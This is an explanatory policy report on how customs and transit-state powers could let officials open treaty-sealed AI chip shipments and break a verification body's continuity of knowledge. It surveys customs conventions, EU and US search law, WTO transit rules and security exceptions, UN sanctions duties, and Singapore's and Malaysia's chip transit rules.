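# Customs inspection and transit-state access as threats to sealed AI chip shipments

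## What is a sealed AI chip shipment, and what is lost if customs opens it?

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. They are expensive, the largest systems need thousands of them, and only a few firms can make them. Researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would govern AI by tracking these chips. Under such an agreement, a verification body (an international organisation or the parties acting jointly) would check that every large group of chips is in a facility open to its inspectors.

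A sealed AI chip shipment is a consignment that the verification body has counted and then closed with a treaty seal, a tamper-indicating device that shows whether anyone has opened the package since the last check. The seal lets the chips travel without an inspector. If the route crosses a transit state, a country between the sender and the receiver, the package falls under that country's customs law, and its officers can usually open it. If they do, the verification body loses continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that the items in the package are the ones it last verified, with nothing removed, exchanged or added. A custody break is any period or event after which the verification body can no longer claim to have that evidence.

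No agreement in force requires such shipments. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

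### Why an agreement would put chips on the road

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards AI much smarter than humans, which the team's members think could cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for the treaty is missing.

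The treaty would measure chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Any set of chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in computing power or memory would be a covered cluster. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to find all the covered clusters in its jurisdiction and move them into declared facilities. It would also have to give the verification body a register of their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, but a single large server such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 exceeds the limit.

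The number 16 is based on how long training would take. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations and puts runs above 10^22 under monitoring. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach the monitored level in 7.3 days and the prohibited level in two years, which the draft describes as somewhat impractical for someone trying to cheat. For anyone shipping chips, the same figure suggests that losing even a few boxes is worth worrying about.

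Consolidation could leave most data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents where they are, provided the verification body can secure them. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a manageable number of larger sites, but their owners would keep title to the chips and use them remotely. Each party would consolidate within its own jurisdiction, so most of these shipments would presumably be domestic.

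The draft requires the verification body to track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installs it in a declared facility, with notice and approval for each transfer. TSMC of Taiwan holds around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Tracked chips would therefore ship from very few places to many, and a good share of them would cross borders.

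*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for illicit data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training will let many scattered sites work as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. The verification body would locate each chip once, at the factory or by inspection, and then keep monitoring it. If it lost track of a chip during a journey, it would have to fall back on the kind of search that tracking was meant to avoid. The MIRI draft also provides other tools, including intelligence gathering, inspections on suspicion and protection for whistleblowers, so a lost crate could still be recovered, but it would be much harder to find than one that had been tracked throughout.

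### One shipment from plant to data centre

In this example, 256 new AI chips, each rated at one H100-equivalent, leave a packaging plant in State A in eight crates of 32, bound for a monitored data centre in State B. Both states have joined the agreement. No direct cargo flight connects them, so the crates change aircraft at an airport in State T, the transit state, which may or may not have joined. Moving goods between aircraft or ships at an intermediate stop is called transshipment. The example leaves out the extra leg to a server assembler that real shipments would often include.

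Each crate holds twice the 16-chip limit. Read literally, the draft's definition of a covered cluster includes any set of chips above that limit, so every crate already qualifies. Under the drafters' assumptions about speed, the chips in one crate could reach the prohibited level of training in about a year, and the whole consignment could reach it in about 46 days.

| Stage | Who holds the crates | Who else may get at them |
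|---|---|---|
| Packaging plant, State A | Plant operator | Inspectors, who count the chips, list serial numbers and apply treaty seals |
| Road to the airport | Haulage firm | State A's police and customs |
| Departure airport | Cargo handler | State A's export customs and security screeners |
| First flight | Airline | Normally nobody |
| Transit airport, State T | Cargo handler, under customs control | State T's customs, police and security services |
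| Second flight | Airline, perhaps a different one | Normally nobody |
| Arrival airport, State B | Cargo handler | State B's import customs |
| Road to the data centre | Haulage firm | State B's police and customs |
| Data centre, State B | Data centre operator | Inspectors, who check the seals and compare serial numbers |

Commercial firms, not the verification body, hold the crates all the way from the plant to the data centre, and they are subject to the law of whatever country they are in. If something goes wrong in State A or State B, the verification body can demand an explanation from a government that has accepted duties under the treaty, but State T may have no such duties. An escort could fly with the crates but would still need State T's permission to stay with them overnight in a customs warehouse.

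### What a treaty seal proves

The nearest working model for sealed chip shipments is the seal system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues quote a figure of more than 23,000 IAEA seals in place at nuclear facilities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a seal as a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container.

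A seal works only together with the container and the means of attaching it, so inspectors have to examine all three. A thief could unscrew the floor of a crate and leave the seal on the lid intact. The agency can seal a spent-fuel container to an immovable object so that inspectors don't have to lift it to check the underside. Air cargo has to move, so someone at the data centre must check every face of all eight crates.

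The IAEA uses two types of seal. A passive seal has no electronics and can be used only once. Inspectors identify it by a number and by unique patterns or markings on its body, and they check it on the spot with a reader or, for some types, at headquarters. An active seal is reusable. Its battery-powered circuit monitors a loop, such as a fibre-optic cable, and logs each opening and closing. Cryptography protects the seal's identity and data, and inspectors can read some models remotely.

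For the shipment to State B, the choice of seal matters a good deal because it affects what inspectors can learn if someone opens a crate on the way. A passive seal shows only that the crate was opened somewhere between the plant and the data centre, so it could have happened while any of the hauliers, handlers or airlines had it. An active seal also records when the crate was opened, and inspectors can compare that time with flight records to work out where. If a seal has to go back to headquarters to be checked, technicians may start using the chips before the result arrives, unless they hold the chips until then.

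An intact seal lets inspectors keep relying on their last count, but it doesn't make that count more accurate. If the plant packed 31 chips and a dummy, and the inspectors missed the dummy, the seal won't reveal their mistake. A seal also doesn't prevent theft, since a thief can take the whole crate without touching the seal. A broken seal is even weaker evidence. It shows that access was possible, but not who had it, why, or what they did. The IAEA cautions that an anomaly of this kind does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and its examples of compromised measures include seals broken inadvertently or in an emergency.

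A customs seal can look much the same but serves another purpose. Customs applies it, or accepts one already fitted by someone else, to show that nobody has removed, added or exchanged goods while they were under customs control. The next customs office needs to know that the goods leaving the country are the goods that entered it. An officer can cut the seal, look inside, fit a new one and record its number without reducing customs' assurance, because its own staff opened the crate. For the verification body, the same inspection breaks custody. The new seal covers the crate only from when the officer closed it, and the verification body has only the officer's word for what happened before then.

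### What an opening makes possible

Once a crate is open, someone can remove, exchange, add to or copy its contents. These acts differ mostly in how well a later inspection can detect them.

Removal is the easiest to detect. If someone takes four chips, the inspectors in State B count 28 and identify the missing four by checking serial numbers against the plant's list, though they do not know where the chips went. Four is well under the limit of 16, but small thefts from several crates add up, and the MIRI drafters acknowledge some risk that people could build an unmonitored cluster out of loose chips.

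A more careful thief could exchange the real chips for dummies, such as empty casings or failed chips with copied markings. The count would then still be right. Dead chips would make good dummies, which is one more reason for the draft's rule that broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the verification body certifies their destruction. To catch an exchange, the inspectors would have to power up the chips and test whether they compute at the rated speed. Electronic identities would help somewhat. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that could report their own location using a secret key stored inside them, and warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the report.

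With addition, every chip is present and working, but someone has fitted a small device to a board, swapped a component, or altered the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. Intelligence services have done this to other equipment. Leaked US documents describe staff intercepting network hardware on its way to customers and fitting implants. An implant in an AI chip might be used to spy on the data centre's operator. It might also help that operator falsify the records the verification body relies on, which would be worse for the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, outlines options for detecting hardware backdoors at scale, but it lists a basic step, checking whether a scan of a piece of hardware matches its design, as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors are therefore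 unlikely to be able to do this in a loading bay any time soon.

Copying information from a shipment leaves the goods unchanged, so an inspection in State B cannot reveal that someone in State T took a photograph. Once the shipment is open, someone can photograph the boards, note serial numbers and quantities, read out firmware, or study the seal and any monitoring device to learn how to defeat the next one. Chips fresh from the factory hold no AI models, but servers removed from a small cluster during consolidation might still contain storage drives. Baker and colleagues require any verification scheme they consider to protect models, data and code from theft.

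### Why a lawful opening and a hostile one look alike

Suppose the fifth crate arrives with its treaty seal cut, State T's customs tape across the lid, and a form stating that officers opened it to check the contents against the declaration. The form may be true, because customs officers open crates for ordinary reasons such as a vague description, a weight that does not match the paperwork, or random selection. But an intelligence officer who wanted an hour with the chips would also use customs tape and a customs form, because they are the best cover available. In both cases, someone cuts the seal, handles the chips and closes the crate again.

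An active seal can record when the crate was opened and for how long, but not what was done inside. Its log might show that the crate was open for 37 minutes in the middle of the night, which is long enough to count the chips but also to do much more. The customs form can't settle the matter, because it comes from State T, the state under suspicion. Even if State T's customs service is entirely honest, it cannot easily prove that its officers only looked.

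When a seal is in doubt, the IAEA's answer is to verify the material again, which its glossary calls the ultimate resolution of such anomalies. This works for nuclear material because what matters about a can of plutonium is how much it holds and of which isotopes, and instruments can establish both without destroying the item. It works less well for chips. Recounting and testing the 32 chips would settle whether anyone had removed or exchanged them, but it would leave the possibility of an implant mostly open and would not show whether anyone had copied anything.

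How much this matters depends on what the verification body relies on once the chips are running. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access, because they judge that current chips have too many security holes for remote monitoring. An implant would then have less to subvert, and a careful recheck might restore most of what was lost when the crate was opened. But they hope that monitoring mechanisms inside the chips will eventually take over much of the inspectors' work, and in that case an unexplained 37 minutes in State T would cast doubt on the verification body's own instruments. Under their draft's general rule, hardware that the verification body cannot vouch for stays switched off, under continuing checks. For the fifth crate, that would leave about $1 million of chips, at 2025 prices, idle after what may have been a routine inspection.

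## Why can a country open goods that are only passing through?

Customs law applies to goods when they cross the border, whatever their owner plans to do with them afterwards. A crate bound for State B that spends one night at an airport in State T has entered State T, and State T's customs service has authority over it until it leaves. Customs officers need this authority because a declaration that goods are in transit may be false. If they had to accept it, a smuggler could label anything "in transit" and sell it along the way without paying duty, or move drugs and weapons through the country without inspection.

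The main international text is the Revised Kyoto Convention, a treaty on customs procedures. It is sponsored by the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body of customs services, which says the convention entered into force on 3 February 2006. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 March 2003* (2003), which approved the European Community's accession, reproduces the text. Standard 6.1 of the General Annex, which binds every party, puts all goods that enter or leave a customs territory under customs control, "regardless of whether they are liable to duties and taxes". The convention's definition of customs law covers the movement and storage of goods as well as their import and export, so it applies to eight crates waiting in an airport warehouse.

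Customs control covers every measure that customs applies to enforce customs law, and much of it is paperwork that doesn't require opening the goods. Examination is the part of control in which officers physically inspect the goods to check that their nature, origin, condition, quantity and value match the declaration. The convention is written on the assumption that officers have this power, and its rules mostly concern how they use it. Standard 6.2 limits control to what is needed to ensure compliance with customs law. Standard 6.4 requires customs to use risk analysis to choose which goods to examine and how thoroughly. Standard 3.38 allows officers to take samples only when they need them to classify or value the goods or to apply other national laws.

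None of these provisions requires an officer to suspect wrongdoing. Risk analysis sorts consignments by type, and the World Customs Organization's non-binding *Kyoto Convention General Annex Guidelines Chapter 6 Customs Control* (2000) suggests sorting them by commodity code, origin, routing, value and the trader's record, among other things. A crate of AI chips would probably rate as high-risk because the chips are very valuable for their size, many are subject to export controls, and State T's officers may never have dealt with the sender. Under the guidelines, officers should also use intelligence when deciding what to inspect. A tip from State T's security service would count, so State T could open the crate for hostile purposes and still formally comply with the risk rules.

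Standard 3.36 is more useful to a verification body because it requires customs to let the declarant attend an examination, or send a representative, unless exceptional circumstances exist. The declarant is whoever makes the goods declaration, which for air freight will often be a forwarding agent. The standard does not prohibit that agent from naming one of the verification body's inspectors as its representative. This would be close to a joint opening, in which customs opens the crate in front of the verification body and the two record a check and fit a new treaty seal. But the standard sets no waiting time, and an inspector a day's flight away would arrive after the crate had been closed.

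Customs can also share what its officers learn. Standard 7.4 requires national law to let customs keep information for its own use and, where appropriate, exchange it with other customs services and "all other legally approved parties". If State T's law approves its intelligence service, customs could lawfully give that service photographs of the circuit boards. A state that objected would have little recourse under the convention, because disputes go to negotiation and then to a management committee, whose recommendations bind the parties only if they agreed to that in advance.

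### How transit status changes the rules

The World Customs Organization's *Specific Annex E* (2008) covers two procedures for goods on their way elsewhere. In customs transit, goods travel under customs control from one customs office to another, for example by lorry from a seaport to a land border. Transshipment, as the annex defines it, takes place within the area of a single customs office. The crates in State T would count as transshipped if they changed aircraft at one airport, but they would normally move under customs transit if a lorry took them to a second airport.

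Customs transit and transshipment both suspend duties and taxes, so officers don't need to open a crate to calculate what is owed. The World Customs Organization's *WCO Transit Handbook to establish effective transit schemes for LLDCs* (2014) describes customs transit as also free of economic prohibitions and other commercial policy measures. Officers still have to look for contraband and check that the goods leaving are the ones that arrived. For transshipment, the annex directs customs to take whatever action it considers necessary on arrival to be able to identify the goods on departure and detect interference.

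An officer can do that by putting a customs seal on the outside of the crate, which would leave the treaty seal undisturbed. The annex also permits more intrusive methods. When goods in customs transit should travel under seal but the vehicle cannot be sealed effectively, customs may seal the individual packages, send an escort, or set a strict route and time limit. It may also examine the goods in full and record the results on the transit document, or attach a description based on samples, plans or photographs. A full examination would cause a custody break, and photographing the goods might require one too.

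Under Recommended Practice 17, customs services should accept seals fitted by foreign customs unless the seals are insufficient or insecure, or "the Customs proceed to an examination of the goods". Customs decides when to examine, so the last exception leaves the sender with very little protection. A treaty seal does not get even that protection, because the annex requires a customs seal to carry the word "Customs" and to identify the country and the office that fitted it, and a verification body is not a customs service. The TIR Convention, a separate treaty on sealed road transport, has firmer rules for the journeys it covers.

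States can also decline the annex. The General Annex is compulsory, but each party chooses which specific annexes to accept. The Council of the European Union approved the 2003 accession without any of them, leaving the question for later. Article 2 of the convention also lets any party grant greater facilities than the text requires, so a state would probably not breach the convention by promising not to open treaty-sealed crates, as long as it kept them under control by other means.

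### Examination powers in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), known as the Union Customs Code, lets customs authorities carry out "any customs controls they deem necessary", including examining goods and taking samples (Article 46(1)). Except for random checks, these controls must be based mainly on computerized risk analysis. An officer at a European airport can therefore open a crate because a computer flagged it or because it was randomly selected.

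Under Article 134 of the European Union's customs code, goods from outside the Union come under customs supervision when they arrive and remain under it until their customs status changes, they leave the Union or they are destroyed. Chips in transit never change status, so supervision lasts for the whole stopover. Once customs has accepted a declaration for the goods, Article 188 lets officers examine them and take samples to verify the declaration. The code also lets officers order at any time that goods be unloaded and unpacked for examination.

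Goods that cross the Union under its transit procedure generally travel under a customs seal or some other means of identification. Customs, or a business it has authorised, may remove this, but anyone else, including the lorry driver, may do so only in an emergency that threatens the goods. The rule doesn't protect a treaty seal on the same crate, which the law treats as part of the packaging.

According to Mondaq's *EU Customs Reform*, the replacement for the EU's 2013 customs code entered into force on 20 September 2026 and generally applies from 21 September 2027, so the 2013 rules should govern most shipments until then. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation* (2026) attribute "divergent practices" among the member states to weak governance. Two airports under the same code may therefore treat the same crate differently.

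### Examination powers in the United States

US customs regulations make all merchandise arriving from outside the customs territory "liable to inspection and search". The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so most government searches in the United States need a warrant or at least some ground for suspicion, but border searches are an exception. In *United States v. Ramsey* (1977), where a customs inspector had opened bulky envelopes from Thailand and found heroin, the Supreme Court held that border searches are reasonable simply because they take place at the border. An airport where an international flight lands counts as the border for this purpose, even if it is far inland.

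The Court went further in *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), where officers removed and took apart a car's fuel tank without claiming any suspicion. It upheld the search and left open only whether some searches might be so destructive that a different rule should apply. Unscrewing the lid of a crate is much less invasive. An older statute does require "reasonable cause to suspect" smuggled goods before an officer searches a trunk or envelope, wherever it is, but officers at the place of arrival have broader powers that don't depend on that statute. Federal appeals courts disagree, however, about whether officers need suspicion before forensically searching an electronic device, which could matter for used servers that still contain storage drives.

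Goods on their way to another country can cross the United States in bond, which means that a carrier that has given customs a financial guarantee moves them to the port of exit. Section 1553 of title 19 of the US Code, which authorizes this procedure, exempts the goods from duty and from appraisement, the official valuation of imports, but not from search.

Under both European and US law, an airport officer can open a crate without suspecting anything. European law makes risk analysis the normal way to choose which crates to open, along with random checks. US constitutional law leaves the choice almost entirely to the government, but in practice US officers also rely on risk targeting because they couldn't open everything.

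### Flying over, sailing past, stopping and unloading

A state's power over a package depends heavily on whether the aircraft or ship carrying it stops in that state. Most of the rules come from the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The conventions treat state aircraft and warships separately from civilian craft.

**Overflight.** Every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, so an aircraft that crosses without landing is legally inside the country. In practice, customs officers can't reach its cargo, and customs rules reflect this. The European code, for example, waives the advance declaration for goods that pass through the Union's airspace or territorial waters without a stop. But a state can require an aircraft to land. Article 5 of the Chicago Convention lets non-scheduled flights, which include most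 cargo charters, cross without prior permission, subject to that right. Scheduled services need prior permission, which many states have given one another in a separate agreement. Once the aircraft has landed, the rules for a stop apply.

A coastal state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Ships of all states have a right of innocent passage through it, provided they keep moving and do nothing that threatens the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The coastal state may make customs laws that apply to passing ships, but it must not hamper innocent passage. Article 27 of the Law of the Sea Convention also discourages it from boarding a passing ship to investigate a crime committed on board during the passage, with exceptions such as drug trafficking or a crime whose consequences extend to the coastal state. A container ship that sails past Singapore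 therefore faces much less risk of a customs inspection than one that docks there. Article 27 does not limit boarding when a ship has just left one of the coastal state's ports, so such a ship has weaker protection.

A country's officers may order a crate off for examination even if it was meant to stay on board during a stop. Article 16 of the Chicago Convention lets a state's authorities search foreign civil aircraft on landing or departure, without unreasonable delay. A ship in port is in the state's internal waters, where innocent passage normally no longer applies. Shippers call goods that stay in the hold "freight remaining on board", and both the European Union and the United States require advance data on it for sea freight. Officers have practical reasons to leave a crate where it is, because unloading it can mean moving many others and delaying the whole flight.

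Unloading the crates into a warehouse for transshipment removes these obstacles. Customs then controls the crates, perhaps for many hours, in a place equipped for examination, and the aircraft that brought them has left.

| Situation | Legal access to the crates | Practical access |
|---|---|---|
| Overflight | None while airborne, but the state can require a landing | None |
| Passage through territorial waters | Narrow, with exceptions for certain crimes and for passage that is not innocent | Poor, since officers would have to open a container at sea |
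| Stop without unloading | Broad, including a search of the aircraft or ship | Moderate, since the crates are in the hold |
| Unloading for transshipment | Full customs control | Good |

A direct flight over State T would remove most of the problem for the shipment to State B, and the next best choice would be a refuelling stop with the hold closed. Neither is entirely safe, because bad weather or an engine fault can force an aircraft to make an unplanned landing in another country, whose officers then have the same right of search as at a scheduled stop.

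### Would trade law ever forbid an opening?

The best-known protection for goods in transit is Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It gives traffic between other members freedom of transit by the most convenient routes. It applies even if the goods change vehicles or are stored in a warehouse, as long as the journey begins and ends outside the transit country. The article does not cover the operation of aircraft but expressly covers the goods they carry, so the crates in State T qualify if the states concerned are members.

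Freedom of transit is a right to pass through a country, and the article leaves room for customs involvement. A member may require transit goods to enter at the proper customs house, but it must not subject them to "unnecessary delays or restrictions" unless they have failed to comply with its customs laws. If State T's officers open one crate because the declared weight is wrong, look inside and release it in time for the next flight, it's hard to see any breach, because the check has a purpose and hardly delays the crate. Those few minutes are enough to cause a custody break for the verification body, but GATT was written to stop governments from taxing or obstructing trade. When a crate arrives on time with its contents intact, the harm that the article was meant to prevent has not occurred.

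Article 11 of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, is stricter. Its sixth paragraph bars customs controls on transit goods that are more burdensome than necessary to identify the goods and ensure that they meet the transit requirements. A sender could reasonably argue that if the papers match, the seals are intact and an X-ray shows 32 processors in their trays, officers have identified the goods and opening the shipment adds nothing. State T could answer that an X-ray may not distinguish a chip that needs a licence from a similar one that does not, or that its transit rules require an officer to read the serial numbers. Because State T writes its own transit requirements, it has much control over what counts as necessary.

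The agreement also protects goods from unnecessary delays and restrictions after customs has authorised them to proceed. The World Customs Organization's *Freedom of transit* summarises the agreement as prohibiting restrictive measures involving formalities and inspections, except at the offices of departure and destination. This would help a lorry on a long drive between two borders, but it would do very little for the crates in State T, because in transshipment one office handles both arrival and departure.

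A pattern of openings would be easier to challenge than a single one. Article V forbids distinctions based on where goods come from, where they are going or who owns them. State A would have a serious complaint if State T's officers opened every treaty-sealed crate from State A and left similar crates from other countries alone, or if they held crates for weeks without giving a reason. But GATT has a general exception for measures necessary to enforce customs laws, and State T would invoke it.

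One dispute came close to testing how far a transit state can go. In December 2008, Dutch customs officers at Schiphol airport detained a shipment of losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on its way from India to Brazil. The drug was lawful in both countries, but a company held patent rights to it in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities eventually let the shipment's owner send it back to India. India and Brazil began WTO proceedings in 2010, relying partly on Article V, but the case never reached a panel. Their complaint was about the detention, and nobody had reason to argue that inspection alone had harmed the drug, which is the issue in dispute for sealed chips.

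Even a clear breach would leave the verification body without a remedy. Only governments can bring WTO cases, which often take years, and a government that wins normally gets a change in future conduct but no compensation for past breaches. A ruling also can't restore continuity of knowledge after a crate has been opened.

### The security exception after *Russia – Traffic in Transit*

GATT also lets a state set aside its transit obligations for security reasons, and the same exception applies under the Trade Facilitation Agreement. Article XXI(b) permits a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include war or another emergency in international relations, and traffic in arms or in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. For decades, some governments argued that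 the words "which it considers" left the decision entirely to them. A WTO panel first ruled on the point in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a dispute over goods crossing a third country.

Relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014. From January 2016, Russia required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan, and later to Kyrgyzstan, to enter Russia through Belarus instead of directly from Ukraine. The cargo had to carry identification seals with satellite tracking, and drivers had to carry registration cards. Russia also banned the transit of some goods. Ukraine complained under Article V. Russia invoked the security exception and argued that the panel had no power to review its use of that exception.

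The panel decided that it did have that power. A panel judges for itself, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency in international relations exists. The panel described such an emergency as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences alone are not enough. Once an emergency exists, the state may define its own essential security interests, provided it does so in good faith, and its measures need only be a plausible way of protecting them. The panel would not ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

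The panel ruled for Russia, and neither side appealed. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency, and that the transit restrictions were not so remote from that emergency that they could not plausibly be security measures. It added that in normal times Ukraine would have made at least an initial case that several of the restrictions breached Article V.

The ruling would only partly protect chip shipments. State T could not justify opening treaty-sealed crates on security grounds merely because it competes with State A in AI, since commercial rivalry isn't an emergency. If the two were close to armed conflict, State T could easily argue that it needed to see what powerful computing equipment was crossing its territory, and a panel would ask only whether the argument was plausible. State T might not need an emergency if the chips were going to a military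 data centre. The security exception would be easiest to use in periods of tension, when an AI agreement would also be under the most strain.

The part of the test that a panel judges for itself can defeat a state's defence. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the US defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs under the same article because they found no emergency of the required gravity. The United States refused to accept the result and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lost its quorum in December 2019 and could not hear the case. A transit state confident enough to reject a ruling against it could appeal in the same way.

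### When a state has to inspect

Sometimes a transit state must inspect cargo. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, and its sanctions on North Korea include such a duty. Resolution 1874 of 2009 called on states to inspect cargo to and from North Korea if they had reasonable grounds to believe it contained banned items. Resolution 2094 of 2013 made these inspections compulsory. Resolution 2270 of 2016 removed the need for suspicion, so states must now inspect all cargo in or passing through their territory, including at airports and in free trade zones, if it comes from North Korea, is going there, or was brokered by North Korea or its agents.

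The 2016 resolution also requires a state that has reasonable grounds to believe an aircraft is carrying banned items to refuse it permission to fly over the state's territory unless it lands for inspection. GATT does not prevent this, because another part of Article XXI exempts action that states take under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security.

These duties would not apply to a lawful shipment from State A to State B, which would have nothing to do with North Korea. But smugglers lie about their cargo, so a customs service that has to find goods brokered by North Korean agents cannot rely on the stated sender or destination. North Korea might well try to buy advanced chips through intermediaries. Officers who received a credible tip about the fifth crate would want to see inside, and a treaty seal from a body that State T had never recognised would not reassure them.

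Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. Even if State T joined a future chip agreement that barred it from ever opening a treaty seal, it would still have to open the crate if a Security Council resolution required it.

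## What happens to AI chips at transshipment ports today?

Many AI chips already pass through third countries on their way to data centres. They travel as ordinary commercial freight without treaty seals, and how officials handle them is the best available guide to how they would handle a sealed shipment. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Smugglers responded by sending chips through busy ports under false papers, and some governments along the route have since tightened their rules.

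### From Taiwan to the hubs

Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but many buyers receive them inside finished servers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and the rest go through distributors, which usually sell to resellers. There are only a few big distributors, but small resellers operate all over the world. Companies assemble servers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States, Southeast Asia and elsewhere, so a chip may cross several borders before anyone switches it on.

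AI chips are often billed to one place and shipped to another. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Official trade statistics do not show how many AI chips are transshipped, because countries generally leave goods that only pass through out of their import and export figures, and the tariff codes that cover AI chips and servers also cover many other processors and computers.

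*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong as key hubs for diverting chips. Singapore appears in US court papers. CSIS also cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. That figure is hard to interpret because Nvidia could lawfully sell downgraded chips in China for much of the period.

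### Singapore

Singapore's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* requires a permit to export, tranship or bring in transit any strategic goods. Strategic goods are those on a minister's official list of military items and civilian items with possible military uses. A catch-all rule extends the permit requirement to any goods if the person moving them knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles that can deliver such weapons.

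Singapore uses "transit" only for goods that stay on the same aircraft or ship. If State T were Singapore, the eight crates bound for State B would change aircraft there. They would count as transhipped if they had a through air waybill, a transport document that covers the whole journey and names no recipient in Singapore. The permit rule does not apply to a foreign aircraft that is only flying over Singapore, even if an emergency forces it to land.

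Whether the crates need a permit depends first on whether the chips meet the technical specifications in the control list, which Singapore reissued with effect from 1 December 2025. Even listed goods can be exempt. Strategic goods need no clearance documents if they go straight into a free trade zone, a fenced area where normal import formalities do not apply, and stay there for no more than 21 days after arriving by air or 45 days after arriving by sea (Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore, 2025). Singapore Customs' *Individual Permit* limits this exemption to goods outside two schedules of more sensitive items. A carrier that needs a permit should apply at least five working days before loading, according to Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control* (2026).

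Eight crates that spend one night in the zone might therefore pass through without a permit, but officers could still search them. The Act's enforcement powers expressly cover free trade zones, and officers may board any aircraft or ship in Singapore, search every part of it for goods connected with an offence, and order it not to leave. To search a warehouse under the Act, they normally need a magistrate's warrant. A senior officer can search without one if there is reasonable cause to believe that evidence is inside and that waiting would let someone move it. A connecting flight in three hours would easily meet the second condition.

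Officers may also use reasonable force to gain access to anything in the warehouse or aircraft, which would include cutting a treaty seal. An escort from the verification body who blocked them without a lawful excuse could face a fine of up to S$10,000, six months in prison, or both. If officers seize goods, they must generally give the owner written notice with reasons, but the verification body would not normally own the chips. The Act does not require similar notice of a search that ends without a seizure. A separate statute, Singapore's *Customs Act 1960* (1960), also gives a power to open packages and examine goods.

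According to its *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, Singapore Customs uses intelligence and risk profiling to select suspicious cargo for physical inspection at entry and exit points and inside free trade zones. The agency also shares intelligence on strategic goods offences with foreign partners, so a tip from State A's rivals could lead officers to inspect the crates.

Singapore's best-known chip case was brought under a different law. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Ministers said that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. Customs could not have discovered the alleged lies by opening the boxes.

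### Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025

Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the Strategic Trade Act, defines transit more broadly. Goods are in transit whether they stay on the aircraft, are unloaded, or are moved to another one. Passage through the country under international law is exempt. Anyone who exports, tranships or brings in transit an item on the strategic list needs a permit and must attach a statement of how the buyer will use it.

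The government used the Act's catch-all rule for unlisted items to regulate AI chips. Under this rule, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused or will go to a "restricted activity" must give at least 30 days' notice. On 14 July 2025, the trade ministry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit with immediate effect (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). MITI said the measure was meant to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the main list.

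The directive behind the announcement may be narrower. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, says that on a plain reading, the duty to notify applies only if the person moving the chips knows or has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction. The firm could not say whether the ministry would insist on notice in every case. The directive does, however, cover chips from any country, while the announcement mentioned only US ones. For an intentional breach, an individual can be fined up to 10 million ringgit, imprisoned for up to ten years, or both, and a company can be fined up to 20 million ringgit.

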